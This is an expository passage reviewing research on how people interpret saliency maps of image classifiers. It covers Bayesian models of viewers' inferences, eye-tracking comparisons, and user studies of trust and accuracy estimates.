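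The opposite problem, a legible map that misleads, can arise with vision-language models such as CLIP. These models score how well a picture matches a piece of text, so a developer can compute a map for any word. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, describe maps for "cat" that mark a dog in a picture with no cat. The model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and related words have vectors that point in similar directions. If the map depends linearly on the word's vector, then

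map for "cat" = cos θ × map for "dog" + remainder

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Across all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet category names, cos θ averaged 0.59. So for a typical pair, the map for the absent object contains a copy of the map for the present one at 59% strength. Bilgiç and colleagues call this hallucination. Their remedy is to remove from the word's vector whatever it shares with the vectors of other, distracting words, and then compute the map.

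Anyone asked what the uncorrected map marks would correctly say "dog". The map may also be faithful, because the model's score for "cat" follows the same equation, and part of that score does come from the dog. But a viewer could wrongly conclude that the model mistook the dog for a cat, when the model may have scored "dog" much higher. The corrected map fits the word better, but it explains a score computed from an altered vector, not the model's original score. A test that scores maps by whether they mark the named object would favour the corrected map, whether or not it gave people more accurate beliefs about the model.

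### What people pick out when they explain a picture

Researchers also judge saliency maps by comparing them with human explanations, but the comparison depends on how they collect those explanations. The parts of an image that people consider relevant aren't always the ones that help others most. Müller and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people ranked 50 segments of a scene by relevance. The participants ranked the main object first and neglected its surroundings. Other people needed fewer segments to recognise the scene when a model had ranked them than when people had, because the model included more of the context.

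In *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used participants' eye movements instead of asking them to mark the pictures. The 62 participants first named the objects in 160 photographs aloud, as quickly as they could. They then typed an explanation of each label for someone who didn't know the category, such as a young child.

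People looked at a wider area when explaining a label than when naming the object. When explaining, some scanned the picture widely and described visible features, such as black and white stripes. Others focused on the main object and relied more on related concepts, such as "chair" for a sofa. Two computer vision specialists rated the first group's explanations better for teaching a new category (4.4 out of 7, compared with 3.7). But readers who couldn't see the picture guessed the category correctly more often from the second group's explanations (63% of the time, compared with 53%).

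Qi and colleagues compared these eye movements with saliency maps for ResNet-50. The maps were more similar to where people looked when explaining than when naming, and most similar to the gaze of people who scanned widely. RISE was closer to human gaze than Grad-CAM, and a version of RISE that corrects for uneven coverage by the random masks was closest. Qi and colleagues connect RISE's closer match to people's preference for explanations based on observable causes, since RISE measures what happens when parts of the picture are hidden.

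In one of their control comparisons, however, a plain silhouette of the object matched human gaze better than Grad-CAM did, and about as well as ordinary RISE, even though a silhouette contains no information about the model. Similarity to human attention therefore measures a map's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model. Human selections can still help predict what a viewer will conclude from a map, and the Bayesian account in the next section uses them for this purpose.

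### Guessing why the region mattered

The people in that study could type a reason, but a saliency map comes without one, so viewers have to supply their own. They can do so even when the shading is random. In the first study by Schuff and colleagues, one participant saw the word "it" randomly shaded in a sentence where it meant little by itself, and concluded that the AI must be judging the word in isolation.

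The reason people supply depends partly on what they think the highlighting is for. Schuff and colleagues point out that people highlight text for many purposes, such as summarising it or flagging something surprising, and that readers may assume a similar purpose behind a model's explanation. They might take the highlighted words as a summary that is sufficient for the decision, or as evidence that influenced the decision but wasn't sufficient on its own.

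These readings lead to different predictions. Suppose a map marks the lamp room of a lighthouse. Someone who thinks the marked region is sufficient will expect the model to answer "lighthouse" from the lamp room alone. Someone who takes it as one piece of evidence will expect only that covering it would lower the score. In the earlier two-patch example, the first reading is wrong about patch B, which has a RISE value of 0.5 but gets a score of only 0.1 when shown alone.

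Viewers may also want to know why the model chose one label over another. Qi and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to explain events by saying why one thing happened instead of another. A Grad-CAM map for "lighthouse" shows only the evidence for that label. The tower may support "windmill" just as strongly. The model may have chosen "lighthouse" because the image has no sails, but the map cannot show that.

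## How one map changes a prediction: a Bayesian account

After viewers read a saliency map and guess at a reason for it, they still have to decide which label the model gave. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), Scott Yang, Tomas Folke and Patrick Shafto propose a formula for this step. On their account, viewers start with belief projection, expecting the model to answer as they would. They then consider which label they would have justified with a similar map, and shift their belief towards that label.

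The three researchers had also worked on the 2021 prediction experiment, which used a neural network to simulate the human viewer. They acknowledged in 2022 that the network's predictions correlated only weakly with people's answers. Their new theory replaces the network with two ideas from psychology, belief projection and a law about similarity.

### The formula

The theory assumes that viewers follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. If the model chose between two labels, A and B, the viewer's belief that it chose A is

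P(A | map) = P(A) × L(A) / [ P(A) × L(A) + P(B) × L(B) ]

- P(A) is the prior, the viewer's belief that the model answered A for this picture, before seeing the map.
- L(A) is the likelihood, which measures how readily the viewer would have given this map as the explanation for answer A.
- P(A | map) is the posterior, the viewer's belief after seeing the map.

The likelihood depends on how closely the displayed map resembles the one the viewer would have drawn:

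L(A) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − s(A)))

Here s(A) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the displayed map and the viewer's own map for label A, and exp is the exponential function. The positive number λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the two maps diverge. A viewer ignores the map if λ is near zero, but a small difference in similarity is decisive if λ is high. In this formula, the researchers fit only λ to people's answers.

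For s they use cosine similarity. If eᵢ is the importance of pixel i in the displayed map and dᵢ its importance in the viewer's own map, then

s = Σ eᵢdᵢ / ( √Σeᵢ² × √Σdᵢ² )

where Σ means the sum over all pixels. For example, take a picture with just four patches and a displayed map with the values 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. If the viewer's map for label A has the values 1, 1, 0 and 0, the similarity is 1.5 / (1.12 × 1.41) = 0.95. If her map for label B has the values 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, the similarity is 0.25 / (1.12 × 1.5) = 0.15. Cosine similarity depends only on proportions, so a faint map counts as much as a strong one of the same shape.

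The λ in front of the exponential is the same for both labels and cancels out, which leaves a simpler rule for the odds:

odds of A after the map = odds of A before the map × exp( λ × (s(A) − s(B)) )

Only the difference between the two similarities matters.

### A worked case

For one picture in the study, the possible labels were "toaster" and "quill". People who saw no map leaned towards "toaster", while others who saw the map strongly and correctly believed that the model had answered "quill". Some invented numbers show how the formula produces such a reversal.

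Suppose a viewer's prior is 0.7 for toaster and 0.3 for quill. The displayed map has a similarity of 0.3 to the map she would have drawn for a toaster and 0.8 to the one she would have drawn for a quill, and λ is 5. Up to a common factor, the likelihoods are exp(−3.5) = 0.030 for toaster and exp(−1) = 0.368 for quill. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.021 and 0.110, so the posterior for quill is 0.110 / 0.131, or about 0.84.

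The strength of this reversal depends on λ. The same map would raise the belief in quill from 0.30 to 0.41 if λ is 1, to 0.54 if λ is 2, and to 0.98 if λ is 10. Yang, Folke and Shafto do not report which value of λ fitted their participants best.

### Maps that mislead, and maps that change nothing

The rule can also lead a viewer away from the right answer. Suppose a viewer sees a photograph of a barn with a weathervane and gives a prior of 0.8 to "barn" and 0.2 to "flagpole". She would mark the whole building to justify "barn" and only the vane to justify "flagpole". The model correctly answers "barn", but relies mainly on the ridge of the roof and the vane above it, so the map has a similarity of perhaps 0.4 to her barn drawing and 0.7 to her flagpole drawing. With a λ of 5, her belief in "flagpole" rises from 0.20 to 0.53, and she now wrongly predicts that the model answered "flagpole".

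This map may be perfectly faithful, but the viewer goes wrong by assuming that the model says "barn" for the same reasons she would. A map can also make a real error harder to see. If the model answers "flagpole" but the map covers the whole building, with the two similarities reversed, her belief in "flagpole" falls from 0.20 to 0.05.

When a map resembles both drawings equally, it has no effect. Someone asked to justify "Yorkshire terrier" and then "silky terrier" would probably mark the dog both times, so a map that marks the dog cannot favour either breed, whatever the value of λ. The same is true of a map that marks an empty patch of sky, which resembles neither drawing. This result is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' 2021 suggestion that maps expose errors partly by marking features typical of neither category, because a viewer who thinks "that makes no sense, so the model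 must be wrong" is not following the formula.

In this account, even a vague map shifts the prediction towards the larger object. If a map marks nearly the whole picture evenly, its similarity to a drawing is about the square root of the share of the picture that the drawing covers. A barn drawing that covers 36% of the photograph gets a similarity of 0.6, and a weathervane drawing that covers 4% gets 0.2. With a λ of 5, the vague map multiplies the odds of "barn" over "weathervane" by about seven. The study did not test whether people lean towards the larger object when a map is vague.

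### Why the formula uses an exponential

The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who studied how people and animals apply what they know about one thing to another, such as a familiar fruit to an unfamiliar one. In 1987 he proposed a universal law of generalization. It says that if things are arranged in a space where similar ones lie close together, the tendency to generalise from one to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, so each equal increase in distance reduces it by the same fraction. Shepard derived the law by asking how an ideal organism should decide whether two things share a property. He also found the curve in data on shapes, speech sounds, colours and Morse code signals, and for colours it held for pigeons as well as people.

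*The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. The researchers analysed 214,200 existing similarity judgments and collected 390,819 new judgments from 2,406 people, who answered questions of the form "if this animal has a certain enzyme, how likely is it that the other one has it too?" An exponential curve fitted the results closely, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise in the ratings.

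This makes an exponential a reasonable choice for saliency maps, but it does not show that the law applies to them. Marjieh and colleagues, like Shepard, worked out the distances from people's judgments, whereas Yang, Folke and Shafto computed similarity from pixels. If two maps highlight small spots that do not overlap on the same flagpole, their cosine similarity is zero, although a viewer would say that both mark the pole.

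Shepard's law also concerns generalisation from a single item. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) recounts that Tenenbaum and Griffiths extended the law to several items in 2001 and showed that people should generalise less widely as examples accumulate. The saliency formula has no term for the number of examples, so it treats every map as if it were the first one the viewer had seen.

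### The two experiments

Yang, Folke and Shafto tested the theory in two preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and analysis methods before collecting the data. Both experiments used the same 89 photographs, from 30 ImageNet categories that ranged from easy to hard for ResNet-50. The model had labelled 30 of the photographs correctly and 59 wrongly, and about half of the mislabelled ones came from a collection of natural adversarial images.

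In the classification experiment, participants guessed which of two labels, the true one or a foil, the model had given each picture. A control group of 41 saw only the pictures, and another 46 people also saw a saliency map for each one. These numbers exclude people who rushed. The prior for a label was the share of the control group that chose it for that picture. If 70% chose "toaster", the prior for toaster was 0.7.

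In the drawing experiment, other people marked the regions that mattered for a label. The researchers used drawings from 65 people for the true labels and from another 72 for the foils. They averaged the drawings for each picture and label, and used the averages to stand in for the maps that viewers would have drawn.

The researchers made the displayed maps with the same RISE-like method as in 2021, which needs a class to explain. The appendix calls this class only the "targeted prediction", but Yang and colleagues made clear in 2021 that the target is the label the model gave. The researchers then compared the one displayed map with both average drawings.

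A map of this kind therefore carries information about the model's answer. When the model is wrong, the map explains the wrong label, so it tends to resemble the drawing for that label. If participants had always seen a map for the true label, they could have learned much less about which label the model chose. The experiment measures how well people can infer the model's answer from an explanation of it. Hase and Bansal had designed their tests to rule out this kind of inference.

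The table gives the average fidelity in each group, along with what the theory predicted for people who saw maps.

| | Model wrong (59 pictures) | Model right (30 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 33% | 86% |
| With maps | 47% | 83% |
| Theory's prediction, with maps | 45% | 84% |

Participants without maps chose the true label in 73% of their answers, and their results closely match those of the 2021 control group. Participants with maps correctly predicted 14 percentage points more of the model's errors and about 3 points fewer of its correct labels. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the loss may not be real, since I roughly estimate its standard error at 4 points. If both figures are right, maps would improve predictions overall for any model that errs on more than about 18% of cases. The corresponding threshold for the 2021 experiment was 36%.

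Fidelity rose by 8 points on average, but the change varied widely between pictures. Its standard deviation was 17 points, and fidelity fell on 33 of the 89 pictures. Some of those falls are probably due to chance, because with groups of 41 and 46 people, sampling alone can easily produce a 10-point difference on a picture that people disagree about.

### How much of the fit comes from the maps

Across the 89 pictures, the theory's predicted fidelity and participants' actual fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.86. Yang, Folke and Shafto did not preregister this analysis, and most of the correlation does not come from the maps.

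Part of the 0.86 correlation follows from the way fidelity works. People favour the true label, so their fidelity is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong. Predicting that people choose the true label 70% of the time, whatever the picture, would give a correlation of roughly 0.7 with the measured fidelity. Using only the control group's answers as predictions for the people who saw maps would give about 0.8, because those answers also reflect which pictures people find ambiguous. Both figures are estimates from the published averages, and they are ordinary rather than rank correlations, so the comparison with 0.86 is approximate.

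The average squared error, a preregistered measure, is more informative. It is the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a label, averaged over the images. Yang, Folke and Shafto compared the full theory with three reduced versions. In each comparison they fitted λ, where the model had one, on 88 images and tested the model on the one left out. They report only the differences in error between the models, but the spread of the changes in fidelity implies an error of about 0.035 for the prior alone. Combined with the reported differences, this gives approximate errors for the other models.

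| Model | What it changes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full theory | Nothing | 0.021 |
| Pixel-difference model | Measures dissimilarity by adding up the differences between pixels | 0.026 |
| Prior only | Ignores the map | 0.035 |
| Beta model | Uses a likelihood that does not rise steadily with similarity | 0.036 |

Taking the maps into account removes about 40% of the error that the prior leaves. The typical miss shrinks from 19 percentage points to 15. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about a tenth of the prior's error to two thirds. Chance differences between groups of this size would produce about 0.008 of the prior's error of 0.035, so no theory could have removed all of it. On these figures, the formula accounts for around half of the real effect of the maps.

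General suspicion does nearly as well, and it could also explain most of the change in 2021. If seeing any map made people choose the true label about 10 percentage points less often, the average drop in this study, that alone would reduce the error to about 0.025. None of the reduced models tests this explanation.

Participants with maps chose the true label 14 points less often when the model was wrong but only 3 points less often when it was right. This is the best evidence against general suspicion as the explanation, since suspicion alone should have lowered both rates by similar amounts. The theory predicted drops of 12 and 2 points, although its formula doesn't use whether the model's answer was right. The difference between the two observed drops is at least twice its standard error, so what the maps marked probably mattered.

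The other comparisons provide less evidence about how people judge similarity. The beta model is a weak rival because its likelihood curve can only peak or dip at a similarity of one half, or be flat, in which case the map has no effect. The full theory's advantage over it supports the idea that people favour a label more as the map resembles their own more closely, but not the choice of an exponential over, say, a straight line. The pixel-difference model is more plausible and came closer to the full theory. Both it and cosine similarity compared pixels in this study, although Yang, Folke and Shafto present cosine similarity as a comparison of features.

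### What the drawings and the averages leave open

The two groups who made the drawings had different instructions. The group given the true label was asked to enclose the named object. The group given the foil was asked to enclose "the critical regions you believe the robot attended to" when it found that category in the picture. The first set of drawings therefore shows where an object is, and the second shows what people think would mislead a robot. The theory requires the explanation that viewers would give for their own answer, and neither set of drawings quite provides it.

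The researchers also excluded people whose drawings differed too much from the consensus, reasoning that attentive people tend to mark the same regions. This removed 95 of the 160 people who drew true labels but only 8 of the 80 who drew foils. They had preregistered a stricter threshold but relaxed it because it left too few participants. The correlation was 0.86 with either threshold.

A simpler strategy that needs only one mental drawing could produce similar results. Viewers might check whether the map covers the object they recognise, choose the true label if it does, and otherwise choose the foil. Since none of the reduced models leaves out the drawings for the foil, the study cannot show that people compare the map with two explanations of their own. To tell the strategies apart, researchers could show different viewers the same photograph with different maps, some resembling the foil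 drawing and some resembling neither drawing. The formula predicts that viewers would strongly favour the foil only with the first kind of map, while the simpler strategy predicts that they would do so with both.

Group averages are a further difficulty because the prior, the drawings and the answers all came from different people. Applying Bayes' rule to an average belief does not generally give the average of the beliefs that individuals would reach. In the toaster example, suppose the prior of 0.3 for quill is an average over two equal groups, one with a prior of 0.5 and the other with 0.1. The map would raise the first group's belief to 0.92 and the second's to 0.58. The average would then be 0.75, whereas the formula gives 0.84 for a viewer with the average prior.

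The theory also treats the share of people who choose a label as a measure of how strongly people believe in it. But if every viewer were 84% sure of quill and chose the more likely label, all of them would choose quill, not 84%. So the formula may describe a group's choices well without describing how any one person reasons.

Yang, Folke and Shafto tested their theory on one classifier, ResNet-50, and one attribution method. They argue that it also applies to other methods and other kinds of model, which is plausible because nothing in the formula refers to ResNet-50. A strong test would be to use the λ fitted to these maps, unchanged, to predict what people conclude from Grad-CAM maps of a newer model.

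Each new picture also needs a set of human drawings and a control group. The researchers used data from 178 people to predict the answers of 46 others. The effort is worthwhile mainly for comparing many maps of the same picture, because the same drawings and prior can be used for all of them. The researchers suggest that software might eventually approximate the drawings.

### Viewers who reason in different ways

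Later models of how people understand explanations divide the process differently. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) separates reading a heatmap into perception, comprehension and interpretation, but gives no formula for the resulting belief. Two models from 2026 do make numerical predictions, and both assume that people choose among several strategies.

The first is CoXAM, which Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built in *Rules or Weights?* after listening to 24 students think aloud. The students predicted how a classifier would label a mushroom or a wine, given six of its attributes. The explanation was either a weight for each attribute or a decision tree (a branching series of if-then rules). Some students with weights did rough arithmetic, while others skipped the multiplication and relied on general impressions, for example that a high alcohol level counts towards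 the second type of wine.

CoXAM imitates a person who has limited memory and dislikes wasting time. It can recall a weight or a rule only if it has used it often or recently enough. It learns by trial and error to prefer strategies with a high value, where

value = chance of a correct prediction − γ × expected time

and γ is the cost that the person puts on each second. Suppose one strategy takes 11 seconds and is right 75% of the time, while another takes 9 seconds and is right 73% of the time. Someone with a γ of 0.005 gets more value from the slower one (0.695 against 0.685), and someone with a γ of 0.02 from the faster one (0.55 against 0.53). CoXAM made a choice of this kind for the wines when both sorts of explanation were available. It favoured the tree, at about 9 seconds, over the slightly more accurate impressions from weights, at about 11.

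Rawshan and colleagues compared CoXAM with 340 participants. Across 12 conditions, its average accuracy correlated with theirs at 0.91 for forward simulation and 0.72 for counterfactual simulation. Memory affected the participants' accuracy too. They predicted the mushroom classifier's label 79% of the time with the tree in view, but 64% without it. Having the weights in view made no significant difference.

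None of these participants saw a saliency map. Rawshan and colleagues point out that people who use one must first identify the objects or concepts in the marked regions, and that CoXAM cannot do this. It could at most describe the reasoning that follows.

Their companion model, *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), is closer to saliency maps because its explanations score the importance of each attribute in a single case. One group of participants saw signed scores, which showed whether an attribute counted for or against a label. Another group saw only positive scores, similar to a Grad-CAM map, which shows only the evidence in favour. CoAX also uses an exponential of distance, but it compares the present case with cases the person remembers, whereas the Bayesian theory compares a map with one the viewer imagines.

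Rawshan and colleagues had 335 participants predict the labels of wines, forests or incomes, then worked out which strategy best matched each person's answers. Apart from those who seemed to answer at random, everyone who saw signed scores appeared to add them up. Among people who saw unsigned scores, 37% to 39% supplied the missing signs from experience and then added the scores, 18% to 37% looked for past cases that were similar on the most important attributes, and 22% to 35% ignored the scores and relied on attributes that had seemed informative before.

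These percentages depend on CoAX correctly describing how people reason, and the evidence for that is mixed. CoAX predicted individual answers more closely than three standard machine-learning models did. But two of the three did better than CoAX for signed scores on a measure that penalises models for having more adjustable parameters.

If viewers of saliency maps are as divided as the people with unsigned scores, a single λ will be wrong for many of them. Someone who ignores the map has a λ of zero, and someone who follows it closely has a high one. Fitting the Bayesian formula to each person's answers, instead of to the average for each picture, would show how many viewers are of each kind.

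## What people conclude about how often the model is right

The Bayesian account describes viewers who have to guess the model's label. Outside experiments, viewers usually know the label and want to know whether to believe it. A saliency map can influence this judgement too. Viewers tend to accept the label if the map marks the parts of the picture they would have used themselves, and they suspect an error if it marks something odd. Müller cites a 2021 study by Ray and colleagues in which people inferred that the AI was correct when the map marked informative areas. Over many pictures, these judgements shape people's beliefs about how often the model is right.

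### What an odd map is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much an odd map should count:

odds that the label is right after an odd map = odds before × (share of right labels with odd maps / share of wrong labels with odd maps)

Suppose a model labels 80% of pictures correctly, and its saliency maps look odd for 60% of its errors but only 20% of its correct labels. An odd map should then lower a viewer's confidence in a label from 80% to 57%, and a sensible map should raise it to 89%. If odd maps were equally common among right and wrong labels, seeing one should not change the viewer's confidence. Viewers seldom know how often a model's maps look odd for right and wrong labels, and these rates differ between models.

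A model can use odd features and still be right. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a network that detects objects in photographs. In one picture the network correctly detects a train, and the map is red over the rails below it. In another it detects a train where there is none, and the map is red over something that resembles rails. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to recognise trains by their rails. A viewer who expects it to rely on the carriages would find both maps odd, but would be wrong to reject the first detection. Rails usually go with trains, so a network that relies on them can be right most of the time.

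A model can also rely on the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer. Müller describes a 2022 experiment by Colin and colleagues with a model that often confused two similar species of fox. The maps did not help people learn which species the model would choose, presumably because they looked almost the same for right and wrong answers. As with the two breeds of terrier, a map that highlights the animal is consistent with either label.

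Saliency maps are least informative when a model misses something. If the model fails to find a cat, the map for "cat" marks very little because the model found little evidence of one. Viewers can see that evidence is missing, but not which feature would have provided it.

People also reason in the opposite direction, from whether a label is correct to whether a feature matters. Müller reports a 2022 finding by Balayn and colleagues that people take the features marked in correctly labelled pictures to be relevant and those marked in wrongly labelled ones to be irrelevant. Someone who reasoned this way about the trains would conclude from the correctly labelled picture that rails matter to the network, and from the wrongly labelled one that they don't.

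### Odd explanations and perceived accuracy

If people treat odd maps as signs of error, a model with odd maps should seem less accurate than it is. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 60 students, who saw 40 photographs labeled as cats or dogs, apparently by a classifier. The experimenters had actually chosen the labels, so that 95% were right for some participants and 70% for others. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so participants could see how accurate the system was.

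One group of participants saw no explanation, a second saw red boxes over features that identify the animal, such as its eyes, ears and paws, and a third saw boxes over the background or plain patches of fur. The experimenters drew the boxes by hand and refined them with the help of 14 other people until the difference between the two kinds was clear. The boxes resembled simple saliency maps but didn't explain anything, since there was no model.

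Participants then looked at 50 new photographs, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the system would classify each one correctly. Those who had seen the odd boxes expected significantly more failures than either of the other groups. The type of explanation accounted for about 29% of the variation in these predictions. Participants also estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage, and those who had seen odd boxes gave lower figures than those who had seen none.

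Sensible boxes did not raise people's estimates of how often the system was right above those of the group without explanations. The estimates had little room to rise when the system was right 95% of the time, but more when it was right 70% of the time. The experiment had only about ten people in each combination of accuracy and explanation, so it could have missed a small increase.

Nourani and colleagues say that participants who gave the lower estimates underestimated the system, since they had seen how often it was right. That is fair for the 40 labels, but someone who believes that a classifier recognises dogs by the grass around them has good reason to expect mistakes when the dog is on a sofa. No real classifier labelled the new photographs, so it is unknown whether these pessimistic predictions would have been wrong. Nourani and colleagues themselves point out that a model may use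 a region that means nothing to a person.

### Predicting successes and failures from examples

Alqaraawi and colleagues used real saliency maps from a real model, an older convolutional network called VGG16 that they adapted to detect 20 kinds of object. They deliberately kept its performance below the best then possible because they wanted to see whether people could learn its weaknesses. Their 64 participants, who all had a technical background, predicted whether the network would detect a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of another seven.

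Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar pictures with the network's results. Six were correct detections, three were misses and three were false alarms, where the network detected an animal that wasn't there. Half the participants also saw a map, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, beside each example. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they had to make a prediction about, so the map could not give away the answer. Independently of the maps, half the participants saw the network's scores for each example.

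People who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who did not (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, that is less than one more correct prediction per person. The scores had no significant effect on how many results people predicted correctly, and neither maps nor scores changed how confident people were in their predictions.

The choice of photographs makes the absolute figures hard to interpret. Of the 14 photographs, six were correct detections, four were misses and four were false alarms. None showed the network correctly detecting no animal. Someone who always predicted that the network would detect the animal would have scored 71%, better than either group. The network was right on only 43% of the photographs, so someone who always expected it to be right would have scored 43%. Participants expected it to be right on 67%, so they greatly overestimated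 its performance on this difficult set.

Across all groups, participants predicted 79% of the correct detections, 47% of the false alarms and 37% of the misses. In a passage about people who saw maps, Alqaraawi and colleagues give higher figures for the errors, 49% of false alarms and 44% of misses. If these figures cover only the groups that saw maps, then people without maps predicted only about 45% of false alarms and 30% of misses, but did equally well on correct detections. The maps would then have helped people predict only the network's errors. This is a reconstruction from published averages, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not support conclusions about each type of result.

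The maps had a much larger effect on the features people named. Participants listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to in each photograph. The experimenters separated features with a definite location on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or a saddle, from general properties such as colour, background and image quality. Located features made up 84% of the answers from people who saw maps and 55% from those who didn't. For horses, people who saw maps more often mentioned the legs, outline, tail and belly, while those who didn't more often mentioned the background and colour.

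Participants could therefore notice what the maps marked without becoming much better at predicting the network. Knowing that a horse's legs affect the score does not tell them how much the score would fall if the legs were hidden, or whether the network would recognise legs seen from another angle. Contrast and lighting may also affect the result, but a saliency map cannot mark them because they have no location. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may even draw attention away from such properties.

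In another experiment from 2020, which Müller reviews, maps made people's predictions worse. Shen and Huang asked people to work out which label a model had given to pictures it misclassified. People did worse with maps when the model had confused things that look alike or had relied on a background that often goes with the wrong class. Maps made no difference when the model had labelled another object in the picture, had attended to only part of the right object, or when the supposedly correct label was wrong.

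The failure with similar-looking things fits the fox example. The result for backgrounds is more surprising, because a map that marks the background should reveal the problem. People can see that something is wrong, however, and still not know which label the model gave. Participants in the 2021 experiment by Yang and colleagues had only two labels to choose from, so anyone who doubted the true label picked the model's wrong one.

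### Results across 68 studies

Müller's review includes 47 studies that compared giving people saliency maps with giving them no explanation. Of these, 26 (55.3%) found at least one benefit, 33 (70.2%) found at least one null result and 14 (29.8%) found a negative effect. The counts add up to 73 because some studies found more than one kind of result.

The categories overlap because one study can report several outcomes. A study would count in all three, for example, if maps improved people's accuracy when the model was wrong, reduced it when the model was right, and left their speed unchanged. Studies with more measures have more chances to find no effect on at least one of them, which may be one reason the no-effect category is the largest.

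The percentages are not effect sizes, because they show what share of studies found an outcome, not how large or consistent it was. A study that found a clear benefit overall and a harm in one condition adds equally to both counts, and a study with 20 participants counts as much as one with 600. Müller did not exclude studies for poor methods, and only 53% of the 68 studies reported statistical tests of human performance. The figures therefore don't mean that maps have a 55% chance of helping.

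Five of the reviewed studies asked people directly whether a model would be right. Maps helped in two of them, including one by Alqaraawi and colleagues, and didn't help in two others. In the fifth, by Alipour and colleagues in 2020, maps helped when the model was wrong but not when it was right.

How much maps help depends on whether the AI is right. This is one of the clearer patterns in the review, but its direction changes with the task. When people judge the AI, for instance by predicting its label, maps help mainly when it is wrong. The experiments by Yang and colleagues fit this pattern, since maps raised specificity and tended to lower sensitivity. Maps help people judge the image, for instance by deciding whether a scan shows a disease, mainly when the AI is right. Müller's explanation is that people judging the AI need to notice that it has made a mistake, while people judging the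 image need to find the right part of it, and the map of a wrong output may lead them to the wrong part.

The first half of this pattern has exceptions. Besides the fox experiment and the one by Shen and Huang, Müller mentions a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues in which maps led people to accept wrong predictions. In these cases too, she suspects that the maps looked much the same for right and wrong outputs. Her evidence also suggests that maps are more useful when a model relies on a spurious cue elsewhere in the picture than when two classes share the same features.

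There is less evidence for the second half of the pattern, which depends on a 2019 study of doctors by Sayres and colleagues and several studies in which people learned to tell similar categories apart. In two of the learning studies, participants predicted which of two similar kinds of leaf the model would name, a task that Müller elsewhere classifies as judging the AI.

She acknowledges that little separates the two kinds of task. In one study, people decided whether to accept a model's label for a picture, and in another, they decided whether a fragment of a picture matched a word. The two decisions have the same structure, but she counted the first as judging the AI and the second as judging the image. Sorting the studies differently might weaken the pattern.

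### Agreement with wrong outputs

Several studies in the review found that maps made people agree with the AI more often, including when it was wrong, without making their own decisions more accurate. In the study by Sayres and colleagues, maps led doctors to report disease in images that showed none. Müller also cites evidence that people repeat a model's errors more often when its maps are easy to use.

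Greater agreement with an AI can make people's decisions better or worse overall, depending, as with predictions, on the model's error rate. If the AI is right 80% of the time, decisions get worse overall only if agreement with its wrong outputs rises by more than four times as many percentage points as agreement with its right ones. In medicine, greater agreement could do more harm than good even if decisions improve on average, because a single wrong diagnosis may seriously hurt a patient.

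In a 2023 study by Cau and colleagues, people who saw saliency maps agreed more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones than people who saw no explanation. Ideally, a map would increase agreement only where it is warranted. Showing people the AI's confidence scores, by contrast, allowed them to adjust their agreement to its confidence.

The quality of the maps also mattered less than one would expect if people used them as evidence. In a study by Chu and colleagues (2020), people guessed the age of faces with an AI's help and were as accurate with distorted maps as with normal ones. Maehigashi and colleagues (2023) found that maps that were well placed and easy to interpret led people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. A sensible map can therefore increase agreement even when it is not evidence that the output is correct. The sensible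 boxes in the study by Nourani and colleagues did not raise estimates of accuracy, but the two findings are compatible, because a person can accept more individual labels without changing their opinion of the system's overall accuracy.

### Estimating accuracy from different kinds of map

Müller searched the literature in February 2024, so her counts leave out everything published since. A later experiment measured people's beliefs about performance directly. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) had graduates in information technology estimate what percentage of pictures ResNet-50 labels correctly in each of 12 ImageNet categories. For each category, participants saw three pictures with their maps, and then also predicted which of six other pictures the model would label correctly.

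Each participant saw maps from only one of three attribution methods: Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation. For photographs, LIME divides the picture into pieces, alters them to see which affect the output, and shows the important pieces separately. Guided Backpropagation traces the model's score back to the pixels, keeping only the positive signals, and produces maps that look like fine drawings of edges. Kares and colleagues initially predicted that Guided Backpropagation would do best, because they thought human perception favours edges over surfaces.

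The table gives the results for the 166 participants in the analysis. The second column shows how far the average estimate was from the model's true accuracy, in percentage points. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 5, and the last column gives the number of mathematical metrics on which each method scored best.

| | Miss in accuracy estimate | Wrong predictions for single pictures | Trust in the classifier | Best score, out of 7 metrics |
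|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 | 37% | 3.22 | 2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 | 39% | 3.19 | 4 |
| LIME | 21.3 | 40% | 3.27 | 1 |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates than the other two methods, but only by two or three points. Its advantage in predicting single pictures was significant only against LIME. Every group was typically off by about 20 points, so someone might believe the model is right 60% of the time when the true figure is 80%. The experiment had no group without maps, so it cannot show whether any method improved on the pictures alone.

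Participants trusted the classifier about equally with all three methods, even though their estimates were slightly worse with some methods than with others. They also gave similar ratings for trust in the maps and satisfaction with them. The study could have missed differences in these ratings of up to about a third of a point on the five-point scale.

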